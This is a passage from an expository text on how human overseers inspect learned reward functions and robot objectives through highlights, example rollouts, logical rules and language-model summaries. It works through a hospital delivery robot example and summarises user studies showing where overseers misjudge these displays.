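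The researchers checked this with made-up images. When they removed the goal, the score was close to 1, even though the system had not reached a goal. When they put many goals on the screen, the score was negative. Someone who knew only that the goal affected the score would probably have assumed that the model rewarded reaching it.

This rule did little harm at first. Systems trained on the learned reward did almost as well as systems trained on the true one, even in a version of the game with two goals. But the learned reward would fail badly if the game had an object that removed all the goals, because the system would head straight for that object. The highlights helped the researchers find a hidden rule but could not show whether it affected behaviour.

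In the game Seaquest, the highlights fell mostly on the score display. The reward model could detect when a point was scored from changes in those pixels, without learning anything about submarines. An overseer can catch this defect more easily, because the highlighted object plainly has nothing to do with playing well.

Highlighted words have been a popular way to explain language systems, but people misread them in predictable ways. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews and asked how important a given word had been to a model. The colours were random, so participants could rely only on the display and their own assumptions. Darker colours raised ratings by far the most, as they should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word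 has a larger coloured box. Words in short sentences also got higher ratings.

Some people let their own opinions affect their ratings. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher than other words of the same colour, and one participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they could not see why it would matter. This could be the most harmful of the errors for an overseer, because a reward model that gives points for punctuation is defective, and an overseer who finds that defect implausible would discount the evidence for it.

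Schuff and colleagues found the word-length effect again in German and with highlights computed from a real model, and *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it on Wikipedia text. Replacing colours with small bars removed the word-length effect but left most of the others. From these results, we can predict that people reading a highlighted chatbot answer will overestimate how much long, emotional words affect its reward and underestimate how much commas and formatting do.

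Readers also judged a colour partly by its rank within the sentence. If they do the same with reward maps, the choice of colour scale could hide the delivery robot's defect. Suppose a designer maps only the penalty for closeness and always makes the worst place dark red. The map looks the same whether the weight is the intended −0.4 or the learned −0.05. A fixed scale would show the difference, but one extreme value can make smaller differences hard to see. If a staircase scores −100, the day room at −5 and the hall at −1 are only 4% of the scale apart. Printing the numbers on the map should help in both cases.

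### Rejecting an objective from its highlights

An overseer can also use these displays to reject a learned objective. Mahmud and colleagues designed a procedure in which a tester picks a situation from the training data and asks the system to explain its reward there. The system returns the reward and a number for how much each feature influenced it, and the tester accepts or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the system shows explanations from other reward functions that fit the data. The tester picks the one closest to what they intended, and the system updates its reward function.

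Their example is a self-driving car that has only seen dogs with their owners. It may have learned to stop for people with dogs but not for dogs alone, and no recorded drive would reveal this. But if the tester asks about a person walking two dogs and the explanation shows that the dogs have little influence on the reward, the tester can reject that reward before the car encounters a dog alone.

Whether the numbers have signs matters a great deal. For a linear reward, a signed explanation of this type is the list of weights, so one correct explanation from the tester reveals them all. Ordinary saliency maps show only sizes, which leaves up to 2ᵈ possible reward functions for d features, or eight for the delivery robot's three. In the simulated dog-walking task, feedback on unsigned explanations led to an average loss of 15.6 points, compared with 4.2 without feedback on explanations and 2.0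 with feedback on signed ones. From the unsigned explanations, the system had learned that dogs were important but not whether to avoid them.

The experiments used no human testers, so they show what the procedure can achieve when the feedback is correct. A person might make the same mistakes as Schuff's participants, rejecting a sound explanation because it attributes influence to something they consider trivial, or accepting a bad one because the dogs are highlighted and the sign is missing.

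## Examples of behaviour

An overseer can watch the robot work instead of studying weights and scores. Researchers call a recorded or simulated run of a system acting on its objective a rollout. A nurse who cannot read a table of weights can still see a robot cut through a crowded day room. But a rollout does not show the objective itself, so the viewer has to infer it from what the robot does, then use that inference to predict what it will do elsewhere.

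Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, showed people runs of two simulated robots and asked them to predict new runs. Of the 25 people who had to explain their predictions in writing, 15 mostly reasoned about what the robot gained or lost from things on the map, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. Those 15 tended to predict more accurately than the rest, although the other groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

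A designer can show one run, a few chosen at random, runs picked to be informative, only high-stakes moments, or two runs side by side. The situations the runs come from strongly affect what a viewer can learn.

### One video fits many objectives

Suppose the overseer watches the delivery robot at night, when it can choose between two empty corridors, one taking 70 seconds and the other 90. The totals are −7 and −9 under both the intended and the learned weights, because there is nobody for the robot to get close to. The robot takes the shorter corridor under either set of weights, so the two videos are identical. More videos of the same empty floor wouldn't help the overseer tell the two sets apart.

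*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car on an empty motorway. The car stays in its lane at the speed limit no matter how its objective weighs efficiency against distance from other cars. Merging near another car reveals more about this trade-off, because the car must either speed up and cut in ahead or brake and merge behind.

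For the delivery robot, we can work out exactly which choices are revealing. Say a quick route saves T seconds of travel but adds P seconds close to people, with no spills on either route. If the closeness weight is −w, the robot takes the quick route when

0.1 × T > w × P

That means T/P must be above 4 under the intended weights but only above 0.5 under the learned ones, so the two objectives produce different videos only when T/P is between 0.5 and 4.

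| Time saved by the quick route (T) | Extra time near people (P) | T/P | Intended choice | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 5 s | 8 | Quick | Quick |
| 40 s (A against B) | 18 s | 2.2 | Detour | Quick |
| 10 s | 15 s | 0.67 | Detour | Quick |
| 6 s | 15 s | 0.4 | Detour | Detour |

The staff wanted each second near people to count for four seconds of travel. A viewer who watches the robot take route A instead of B can tell that its objective is different, but can conclude only that a second near people counts for less than 2.2 seconds of travel. The last two rows together give a much more precise estimate. The robot accepts 15 extra seconds near people to save ten seconds of travel but not to save six, so each second near people must count for between 0.4 and 0.67 seconds of travel.

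This calculation assumes that the viewer measures time exactly, knows both routes, and never misjudges which is better. Real viewers are less exact, so researchers have tried to model them.

### Choosing examples with a model of the viewer

Huang and colleagues treat the viewer as someone who begins with many candidate sets of weights and updates their probabilities with each example:

P(weights | examples) ∝ P(weights) × P(example 1 | weights) × P(example 2 | weights) × …

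A program then looks for the situations whose videos would leave the most probability on the true weights. It adds one example at a time, up to ten, and stops early if no further example would help.

The difficult part is deciding how likely a viewer finds an example under given weights. An exact viewer rules out all weights under which the run is not the best one possible. People often cannot tell the best run from one that is almost as good, so one of the alternative models lowers the probability gradually:

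P(example | weights) ∝ exp(−λ × d)

Here d is how far the run's score falls short of the best available run's score under the candidate weights, and λ is how sharply the viewer notices shortfalls. Suppose the viewer sees the robot take route A. With a closeness weight of −0.25, A would score −12 and B −11.5, so an exact viewer rules that weight out. An approximate viewer with λ = 1 considers it only about 40% less likely than a weight that makes A the best route. By the same comparison, this viewer considers the intended weight of −0.4, under which A falls short by 3.2 points, about 96% less likely.

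Other versions of the model measure how similar two paths look, or treat all runs with the same strategy (such as merging in front) as equivalent. In the user study, people had to predict what a simulated car would do in new traffic. Examples chosen with one of the approximate models prepared them significantly better than examples chosen for an exact viewer. The other approximate models did no better than the exact one, so assuming just any kind of imprecision isn't enough. People did best when the examples also covered every strategy the car used. For the delivery robot, that would mean showing at least one detour along with the shortcuts.

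*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) also accounts for what the viewer already expects. Its example is again a delivery robot, for which crossing mud carries the same penalty as taking three steps. In the first demonstration, the robot takes a two-step detour around the mud, so the viewer learns that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is. The viewer may now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. The next demonstration should contradict that expectation, so the robot drives straight through mud that it could have avoided with a four-step detour. The viewer can now place the penalty for mud between two and four steps.

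To find such examples, their program samples weights the viewer might still believe in, computes what a robot with those weights would do, and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most weights. A method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also selects demonstrations according to the user's current belief about the reward.

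Lee and colleagues tested their method with 216 people and analysed results from 212. Participants knew which features mattered in each of three grid games and had to infer their weights from five to seven demonstrations. They then predicted the robot's best run on six new maps per game. The researchers called a map hard if few of the weights a viewer was likely to infer would produce the correct run.

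| Difficulty of the new map | Correct after standard examples | Correct after examples chosen to contradict expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 83% |
| Hard | 37% | 44% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the overall difference was not. People also reported more mental effort with the new selection and replayed the demonstrations slightly more often. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have been too surprising to absorb.

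The gain on hard maps matters more to an overseer than the loss on easy ones. The choice between routes A and B is a hard case for a nurse who assumes the robot has the ward's priorities, because she would predict the wrong route from the weights she has in mind. But even with the better selection, people got more than half of the hard maps wrong in games with only three features.

Narayan tried another way to confront viewers with their mistakes. One group saw a wrong run, usually the one that most earlier learners had mistakenly predicted, and had to explain and correct it. The groups, with 39 participants in total, did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robot, either immediately or when 30 participants returned a day or so later. With 12 to 14 people per group, the study could have detected only a large effect. In pilot sessions, people often rated a test as more informative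 when it confirmed what they already believed. If overseers do the same, they will give the best ratings to the examples least likely to change their minds.

### Goals that viewers supply themselves

Viewers can also credit a system with goals it does not have. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people to watch systems learning a task and report what they thought was happening. In interviews with nine people about a character crossing a frozen lake, one inference was that it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward had no term for safety.

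A second study gave questionnaires to 34 people. One task showed a robot arm pushing a box of medicine across a table. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the robot's reward depended on the distance to the target, with a large bonus for reaching it. Some participants still thought the robot was trying to place the box safely for the patient. The questionnaire asked directly what goals the robot had, which may have encouraged such answers, and the researchers did not count how many of the inferred goals were wrong.

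If a hospital delivery robot takes an empty corridor because it is shorter, staff who watch a video of this may conclude that the robot avoids patients. The video fits many objectives, and they would be interpreting it according to their own priorities.

Splitting a video into shorter clips may also affect how much people infer from it. In the interviews, people who watched six short clips made about three times as many statements as people who watched the same material in two long videos. This result is only suggestive because there were nine participants, and making more statements does not necessarily mean making more accurate ones.

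### Watching the fault or reading its name

In Merker and colleagues' experiment with a real robot arm, the learned reward improved only after people heard which feature was wrong, not after they watched a rollout or received no guidance. Each of the 12 participants worked under all three conditions and reported what they had concentrated on in their demonstrations. After watching a rollout, they often misidentified the problem and concentrated on a different feature, even though the researchers had just reminded them of the task's aims. After hearing which feature was wrong, nearly all reported concentrating on it.

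The gain of 0.021 after the sentence depended on the extra weight the algorithm gave to the named feature. When the researchers weighted all the features equally, the reward got worse by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When they used the extra weight in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

The sentence directed people's attention to the feature it named, though it did not clearly improve their demonstrations. The algorithm could then reasonably treat the demonstrations as concentrating on that feature. People's movements fit this explanation, since they varied more on the features the sentence had not mentioned. What people said they had worked on is stronger evidence of their understanding, and the rollout did poorly on that measure.

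The sentence also had a weakness, because people interpreted it in different ways. When told that the robot was uncertain about its distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour together with the feature's name.

Five participants preferred the sentence, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred the rollout often described it as something concrete to repair, and one talked of making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Participants reported about the same workload in all three conditions.

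In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, another 12 people chose between pairs of simulated runs, sometimes after reading a sentence that named the feature to focus on. The sentence significantly improved the learned reward, made the questions easier to answer and lowered workload. The algorithm again assumed that people who had read the sentence judged the runs only by the named feature, and that assumption may again explain part of the gain.

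Focusing on one feature also has a limit, because answers about it don't show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the benefit of the sentence therefore peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature. An overseer told only to watch how close the robot gets to people would have the same problem, since some closeness is acceptable. A caption could instead state the trade-off, for example that route A "saves 40 seconds and spends 18 more seconds close to people than the alternative".

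### High-stakes moments

Most of a long rollout is uneventful, so some programs show only the moments when the choice of action matters most. They often find these moments by comparing action values, because the choice matters more when the gap between the best action and the alternatives is bigger.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) compared this kind of summary with a rollout and with randomly selected moments. Participants saw a better and a worse system, then decided in new situations whether to let the system act or take control themselves. People who had seen the high-stakes moments took control significantly more often from the worse system, as they should. But in every high-stakes test situation, they were also more likely to trust either system than people who had seen the other displays. That extra trust would be a drawback for an overseer whose only system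 is the worse one.

A mislearned objective creates a more basic problem, because the program measures the stakes with the same objective that the overseer is trying to check. For example, two corridors might take the same time to travel, but one keeps the robot close to patients for two seconds and the other for 20. The choice between them is worth 7.2 points under the intended weights, more than the 5 points for a spill, but only 0.9 under the learned weights. A summary of the robot's biggest decisions would therefore show it carefully avoiding spills and leave out its choices about how long to spend close to patients.

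The engineer can avoid this by asking the staff which moments matter and choosing clips based on their answer. Even a rough rule, such as "show us every time it passes within a metre of someone", would include moments that matter little under the learned weights.

The kind of test also matters when judging these summaries. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants matched summaries to a system that pursued its goal, one that was short-sighted or one that acted at random. Some of the summaries were videos made with a standard method called HIGHLIGHTS. Two delivery robots that differ in a single weight would be much harder to tell apart.

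### Old and new behaviour side by side

Suppose the hospital retrains the robot and has to decide whether to keep the new version. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this decision with 280 people. Participants corrected a system playing a simple game. The system gained or lost points for collecting coloured balls and lost points for entering lava. After each of five rounds, a program replaced the system with one that fitted the corrections better. The new system was not always an improvement, and the researchers told participants this.

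Three groups then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched them on the board where they had given their corrections, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen version did better on average across 18 boards.

When an update had made the system worse, 72.7% of choices were correct among people who saw the high-contrast board, compared with 42.0% among those who saw the original board. The original-board group therefore kept most of the harmful updates. The high-contrast group was also slightly better at recognising helpful updates, so the high-contrast board did not simply make people suspicious. The original-board group was better at recognising when an update had helped on that particular board, with 89.8% of choices correct, compared with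 77.7% in the high-contrast group.

People were almost equally satisfied with the two displays overall. Those who saw the original board agreed more strongly that they could see how their feedback had changed the system. They were right, but the original board shows little about how the system behaves elsewhere. An engineer would probably get a similar reaction by demonstrating a retrained robot in the same corridor where staff had complained about it.

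The high-contrast method uses the correct scoring rule to select the board. The researchers had written this rule themselves, but a hospital cannot easily provide one.

A designer who doesn't have the correct rule can look for situations where several plausible objectives lead to different behaviour. *CRED* (2026) does this to choose questions for people while a system is still learning their preferences. The program samples many sets of weights that fit the evidence so far and keeps a varied subset. It then trains a simulated system on each set, records a run, and picks the pair of runs that would reveal most about the weights when compared. If the delivery robot's candidate weights for closeness include −0.05 and −0.4, both produce the same run on an empty floor but different runs on a floor with routes A and B. The overseer could then see what the actual robot does there. Nobody seems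 to have tested this use with overseers, and the method would miss the defect if none of the candidates came close to what the staff want.

### Counterfactuals that change one thing

Another kind of pair compares what the robot did with something it could have done, and shows the learned objective's score for each. Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, gives the example of a car that drives straight and scores +4. That score means little alone, but an alternative run in which the car swerves scores +2, which suggests that the objective penalises swerving or getting close to the next lane. The example also shows a difficulty with this format, because the pair doesn't show which of the two is penalised.

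The same ambiguity could seriously mislead a viewer comparing routes A and B. The learned objective scores A at −8 and B at −11.1, and the most visible difference between the routes is that A passes more people. The viewer could conclude that the robot earns points for being near people, when A scores higher because it is faster.

Changing only one feature is safer. For example, two runs might each last 100 seconds without spills, one with 5 seconds close to people and the other with 15. They score −10.25 and −10.75 under the learned objective, so ten more seconds near people lower the score by half a point, as much as five more seconds of travel. They would score −12 and −16 under the intended objective, where the same ten seconds would lower the score as much as 40 more seconds of travel.

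Without the scores, this pair would not help people distinguish the two objectives, because the run with less time near people scores higher under both. A pair should differ in only one feature when the scores are shown, but it needs two features in conflict, as in A and B, when people see only the robot's choice.

Wehner's program generates the alternative runs automatically, using six criteria for a good counterfactual. The most useful was validity, which favours pairs with very different scores. A later version, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), shows only one alternative for each original run so that the user can see more originals. The main test in the thesis used a statistical model in place of human readers. The model learned a substantial amount about the reward from the pairs, but not everything. The pairs therefore contain information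 about the reward, but a person may not be able to extract it.

### Faults that a sample misses

An overseer who distrusts hand-picked examples might ask for 20 random runs instead. Suppose the robot has a fault that appears in 2% of runs. The chance that none of the 20 shows it is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

If a robot commits a fault in 2% of its runs, an overseer who watches 20 runs has about a two in three chance of seeing no fault. At 200 runs a day, the robot would commit the fault about four times a day. The overseer would need to watch 149 runs, or nearly four hours of video at 90 seconds each, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the fault does appear in the first 20 runs, it appears in at least 5% of them, so the robot looks at least two and a half times as faulty as it is.

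Research on risk suggests that people handle such samples badly. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) reports an experiment that gave students the same gambles in two formats. One group read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other learned about them by drawing as many samples as they liked, typically about 15 in total for the two options. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled.

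In what psychologists call the description-experience gap, people who learn about a gamble by sampling its outcomes tend to choose as if rare events mattered less than their probability warrants, while people who read a description of it tend to give rare events too much weight. Much of the gap arises because small samples often miss rare events. For example, someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

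A later review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but it persisted even when researchers almost eliminated sampling error. Longer videos may therefore not close the gap completely, even if people watch them to the end.

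These experiments used gambles with stated or sampled payoffs, so applying their results to rollouts is a prediction. Overseers who watch random runs will probably approve too many systems with rare faults and worry less about a fault they have seen once than people who read how often it occurs.

Curated examples should correct the first of these errors. An engineer can simulate 1,000 runs, find the 20 with the fault and show the overseer one. But curation will probably introduce the opposite bias. If two of five clips show the fault, the overseer may think it happens 40% of the time, because the clips leave out nearly all the runs without the fault, much like a risk graphic that omits the unaffected cases. Each clip should therefore include a count, such as "this happened in 20 of 1,000 simulated runs".

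A program can also select runs only by the properties it measures, so if it does not measure noise, it will not pick out the noisy runs. Playing a few random runs with the sound on might reveal the problem.

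## Rules and written summaries

Sentences are an attractive way to describe a learned objective to people who would struggle with weights or heat maps. They can be exact rules in a logical language, which a computer can check a run against, or loose summaries such as "the robot usually avoids people". Language models now often write the loose summaries, and readers can't tell from the wording whether they are true.

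### What an exact rule permits

Engineers often write exact rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. F means "at some moment" and G means "at every moment". A version called signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities such as speed. Here is one rule for the delivery robot as a formula, as indented English and as a decision tree:

```
Formula   F[0,120](ward) ∧ G[0,120](¬spill)

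English   Both of these hold:
            at some time from 0 to 120 s, the robot is at the ward
            at every time from 0 to 120 s, nothing has spilled

Tree      At the ward by 120 s?
            no  → rule broken
            yes → Any spill by 120 s?
                    yes → rule broken
                    no  → rule satisfied
```

Some systems learn rules like this from examples, much as others learn weights, and the results can be far harder to read. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) quote a learned rule that requires v to stay at 3.31 or more from time 473 to 490 if z stays below 1.69 from 470 to 491, and otherwise requires y to drop below 10.54 at some point from 473 to 491. They also examined 25 papers that called temporal-logic rules interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

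The robot's rule is short and clear, but bad. It forbids route C, which ends in a spill, and allows route B, which takes 110 seconds and keeps away from people. Unfortunately, it also allows route A, because it has no clause about people.

A rule is acceptable only if every run that satisfies it is acceptable. An overseer might picture the robot taking a good route, B, confirm that B satisfies the rule, and approve the rule without checking whether it also allows bad runs.

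### People approve rules they should reject

Siu and colleagues tested whether people can make this check. Their 62 participants included members of the public and researchers who work with such logics. Each question showed a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a rule for the blue team's movements. Blue won by bringing a flag home while avoiding the red players, who never moved.

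Participants chose between three answers: the rule guarantees a win, no plan can satisfy the rule, or the rule allows a plan that loses. After practicing with feedback, each participant judged 30 rules in a mix of the three formats shown above.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. Half of the rules in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that the rule guaranteed a win would have scored about 50%.

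Participants tended to prefer the English version, and several said it helped to see what the symbols meant, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar notation was therefore probably not the main obstacle. Longer and more deeply nested rules did not cause significantly more errors either, although all the rules were short compared with those a real robot would need.

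Participants were usually right about sound rules, which guaranteed a win, and usually wrong about unsound ones, which allowed blue to lose. The margin was large in both cases. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to approve rules an affirmation bias. They suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This shortcut gives the right answer for a sound rule but often fails for an unsound one, because a rule that allows a loss may also allow many winning plans.

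Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses these logics. People with more familiarity scored somewhat higher (correlation 0.28). But these 13 were very confident in their answers, and just as confident when wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident when wrong, though the difference was too small to be useful in practice. A hospital should therefore not treat an expert's certainty about a rule as evidence that the rule is safe.

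The bias could be weaker or stronger in real oversight than in the game. Participants earned the same amount for catching a bad rule as for approving a good one, and they had no experience of how often such rules go wrong. A real overseer who would be blamed for an accident might search harder for bad runs, but one who had already approved fifty sound rules might not search at all.

### Drawing the runs first

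In a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to make people search. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. One group answered directly, while two others had to draw runs first. These two groups had to draw three runs that satisfied the rule and won before approving it, or one that satisfied it and lost before rejecting it. One of the drawing groups also got immediate feedback on whether each run satisfied the rule.

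People who drew runs spent nearly twice as long on the task (36 to 40 minutes, compared with 20) but were not significantly more accurate. Average accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing, 67% with drawing and feedback, and 65% overall. Participants chose between two answers, so guessing would have given 50%, and the 65% is not comparable with the 45% in the first study.

The affirmation bias did not reappear, as accuracy did not differ significantly between sound and unsound rules. This may be because approving a rule took more work than rejecting it, at least for the people who had to draw. The bias may depend on details like this, so it is less firmly established than the low accuracy, which appeared in both studies.

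The drawings help explain why the exercise didn't work. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew broke the rule they were meant to satisfy. But when a rule was unsound, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that did satisfy it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but explored only the cases where the robot won.

One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then ask whether the rule would stop it. An overseer could do the same in the hospital by imagining a robot that tries to disturb as many patients as possible. The rule "reach the ward within 120 seconds and never spill" would not stop that robot, but an overseer who pictured a well-behaved robot would find this much harder to see.

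Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could find such cases and show them to the reader. This seems a better use of the reader's time than drawing, because computers are good at searching through runs and people are needed only to judge what they find.

### Runs that tell two rules apart

Judging one run is often easier than judging a whole rule, as Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Requirements Formalization*. Their program uses a language model to translate an English requirement into several candidate rules, then shows the user example runs that distinguish between the candidates.

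Suppose the hospital asks for a robot that "slows down on meeting a patient". This could mean that it slows for the first patient on each trip or for every patient. The two rules agree on any trip with only one patient, so a video of such a trip is no help. The program would look for a run that satisfies exactly one of the rules:

(rule 1 and not rule 2) or (rule 2 and not rule 1)

In one such run, the robot slows for the first patient and speeds past the second. Staff who reject this run have chosen the second meaning without reading any logic.

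The program picks runs that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so four answers are enough to choose among 16 rules. Eliminating only one candidate per run could take 15 runs. For requirements with more than ten candidates, Mendoza and colleagues report that this method cut the user's effort by a factor of 2.5 on average compared with earlier methods. However, it finds only the best of the candidates, which may not include the rule the hospital actually wants.

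People can also handle simple formulas directly when they do not have to consider every possible run. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic could generally match a description of a car's behaviour to one of four logical queries. Some confused a car behind the system's car with one in front of it. Others did not understand the constraints on the whole run and mostly ignored them. The second error would matter more in a hospital, because constraints are the part of a rule that forbids bad runs.

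### Rules that hold because nothing happened

A system can also obey a rule without ever facing the situation the rule covers. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes the standard example, a rule that every request must eventually be granted. If nobody makes a request, the rule holds automatically, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

For the robot, take the rule "whenever a patient is in the corridor, slow down". Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips and meets a patient on 30 of them. It slows down on 18 of those 30 and fails to on the other 12. It has satisfied the rule on 988 trips, so an engineer could truthfully report 98.8% compliance. But the rule required it to slow down on only 30 trips, and it did so on 60% of them.

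Readers will probably take the 98.8% as a measure of how the robot treats patients, just as people supplied their own reference class when rain forecasts did not state one. A report on an exact rule should therefore include the number of runs in which the rule's condition arose.

### Where written summaries come from

The easiest way to get a plain-language summary is to show a language model some runs or scored answers and ask what the system seems to favour. The model will write a fluent summary even if the material is not enough to settle the question.

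In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked language models to explain the moves of simulated search-and-rescue robots. In some situations, a robot's next step fitted two strategies: clearing rubble as soon as it found any, or exploring every room first. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was given only recorded runs, it explained these steps as clearing rubble. None of these explanations identified the robot's strategy when it was in fact exploring.

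The researchers' own method did much better. It fits a decision tree to the robot's behaviour, then gives the language model the branch that leads to the current move. With this information, GPT-4 identified the exploring strategy in 90% of the ambiguous cases.

GPT-4 seems to have filled in missing information with what a sensible rescuer would do. For the same reason, a summary written from videos of the delivery robot could describe it as avoiding patients, and human viewers might make the same inference.

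Zhang and colleagues also had 29 participants predict the robot's next move before and after reading explanations. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with explanations based on the decision tree as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations written from recorded runs. This implies that those from recorded runs made people's predictions worse.

However, participants did not significantly prefer the explanations that helped them over those written from recorded runs. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy but said it could be true of a robot with a different strategy. The researchers concluded that people accept explanations too readily.

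Participants also tried to mark false information and bad reasoning. Their marks had no significant relation to where the false statements were. The estimate was very imprecise, so people may have some ability to spot errors, but the study gives no reason to rely on it. Readers have little to check a summary against, because a false sentence about a robot can be as clear and plausible as a true one.

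Asking readers whether an explanation "makes sense" does not solve this problem, because they might also say yes to a well-written but false one. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) asked 12 people this question about two explanations, and 75% gave an unqualified yes for each.

A false summary could do more harm than a confusing chart because people act on written statements, as participants did in the robot-arm study by Merker and colleagues.

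### Testing a summary against the reward model

An engineer can check a summary by changing the property it describes and seeing how the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a test and a training method for summaries of chatbot reward models.

Their system starts with two answers to the same question, one of which the reward model scores higher. A language model then writes short claims about which properties raised the winning answer's score. To test each claim, another language model adds the property to the losing answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the winning answer, which should lower its score. The claim passes only if both scores move as predicted.

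One example concerns the question "Why can cattle fly?" The claim was that the reward model favours answering the question directly before giving background. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the losing answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct reply from the start of the winning answer to the end lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. The claim passed, but the first edit also made a muddled answer more clearly correct, so directness may not explain all of the rise.

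The researchers used the test results to train their explainer to favour claims that had passed rather than those that had failed. The trained explainer then wrote claims about 300 new pairs of answers. The ranges in the table cover three reward models and, for the trained explainer, its three versions.

| Source of the claims | Score rose when added | Score fell when removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
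| Fixed list of attributes, such as clarity | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
| Trained explainer | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |

Most of GPT-4o's claims therefore failed, as did more than half of the trained explainer's. For comparison, an irrelevant claim would pass both tests a quarter of the time if every edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may write better claims, but an overseer would still need to test the claims to find out.

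The claims that failed were often accurate descriptions of the winning answer. A language-model judge that read GPT-4o's claims without seeing the scores could tell which answer they described 75–79% of the time. The claims had identified a real difference between the answers, but in many cases that difference did not seem to affect the reward model's scores. A human reader who compares the summary with the two answers will find that it fits and may take this as confirmation that it explains the scores.

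### True summaries that still mislead

A summary can pass the test and still not be sufficient for approval. Another example from He and colleagues asked for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The winning response worked through the steps and got 24, while the losing one just stated 4. The explainer's claim that the reward model favours step-by-step explanations passed the test in both directions.

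The summary "favours step-by-step explanations" is based on an example in which a reward model gave a wrong answer a higher score because it was laid out like a correct one. An overseer who read only the summary would probably approve. Printing one example next to each claim would make such defects easier to notice.

The test also checks only the direction of an effect. For example, the claim that the delivery robot's learned objective rewards keeping away from people would pass, even though the weight on doing so is only an eighth of what the staff want. A sentence stating the trade-off with travel time would be just as easy to read and would reveal the defect.

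Summaries of a whole reward model are also hard to interpret because they combine claims that come from different pairs of answers. He and colleagues found that one reward model favours plain answers with little unnecessary commentary. They also listed padding an answer with redundant explanation as something the same model may wrongly reward. Each tendency could be real for certain questions, but a reader of the list cannot tell which is stronger when they conflict. The most natural mistake is probably to read each claim as a general preference.

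The list was useful to engineers, who need possible faults to investigate more than they need a verdict. It contained six, including polished language, assertive wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. The researchers then retrained the reward models on examples in which the worse answer had one of these features. On a benchmark of such faults, one reward model's average score rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The other two reward models scored 3.1 and 0.4 points higher than they did after training on ordinary data.

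Other methods of finding such tendencies, described by He and colleagues, include searching a reward model's internal activity for patterns with a recognisable meaning and having a language model repeatedly propose a bias and test it. Whatever the method, someone has to put the result into words, and that description needs the same check.

Language models did the editing and judging in these experiments, so the pass rates measure whether the claims are faithful descriptions, not whether people draw the right conclusions from them.

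### Explanations trained on people's decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. In the main task, people judged whether a short post came from a person or an AI. The explanations listed only things to look for, such as informal language or neatly balanced phrases, without giving a verdict.

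Researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read a post with an explanation, and used them to train a small model to predict what people would decide after reading a given explanation. They then trained the explainer to write explanations that the small model predicted would most often lead to a correct decision.

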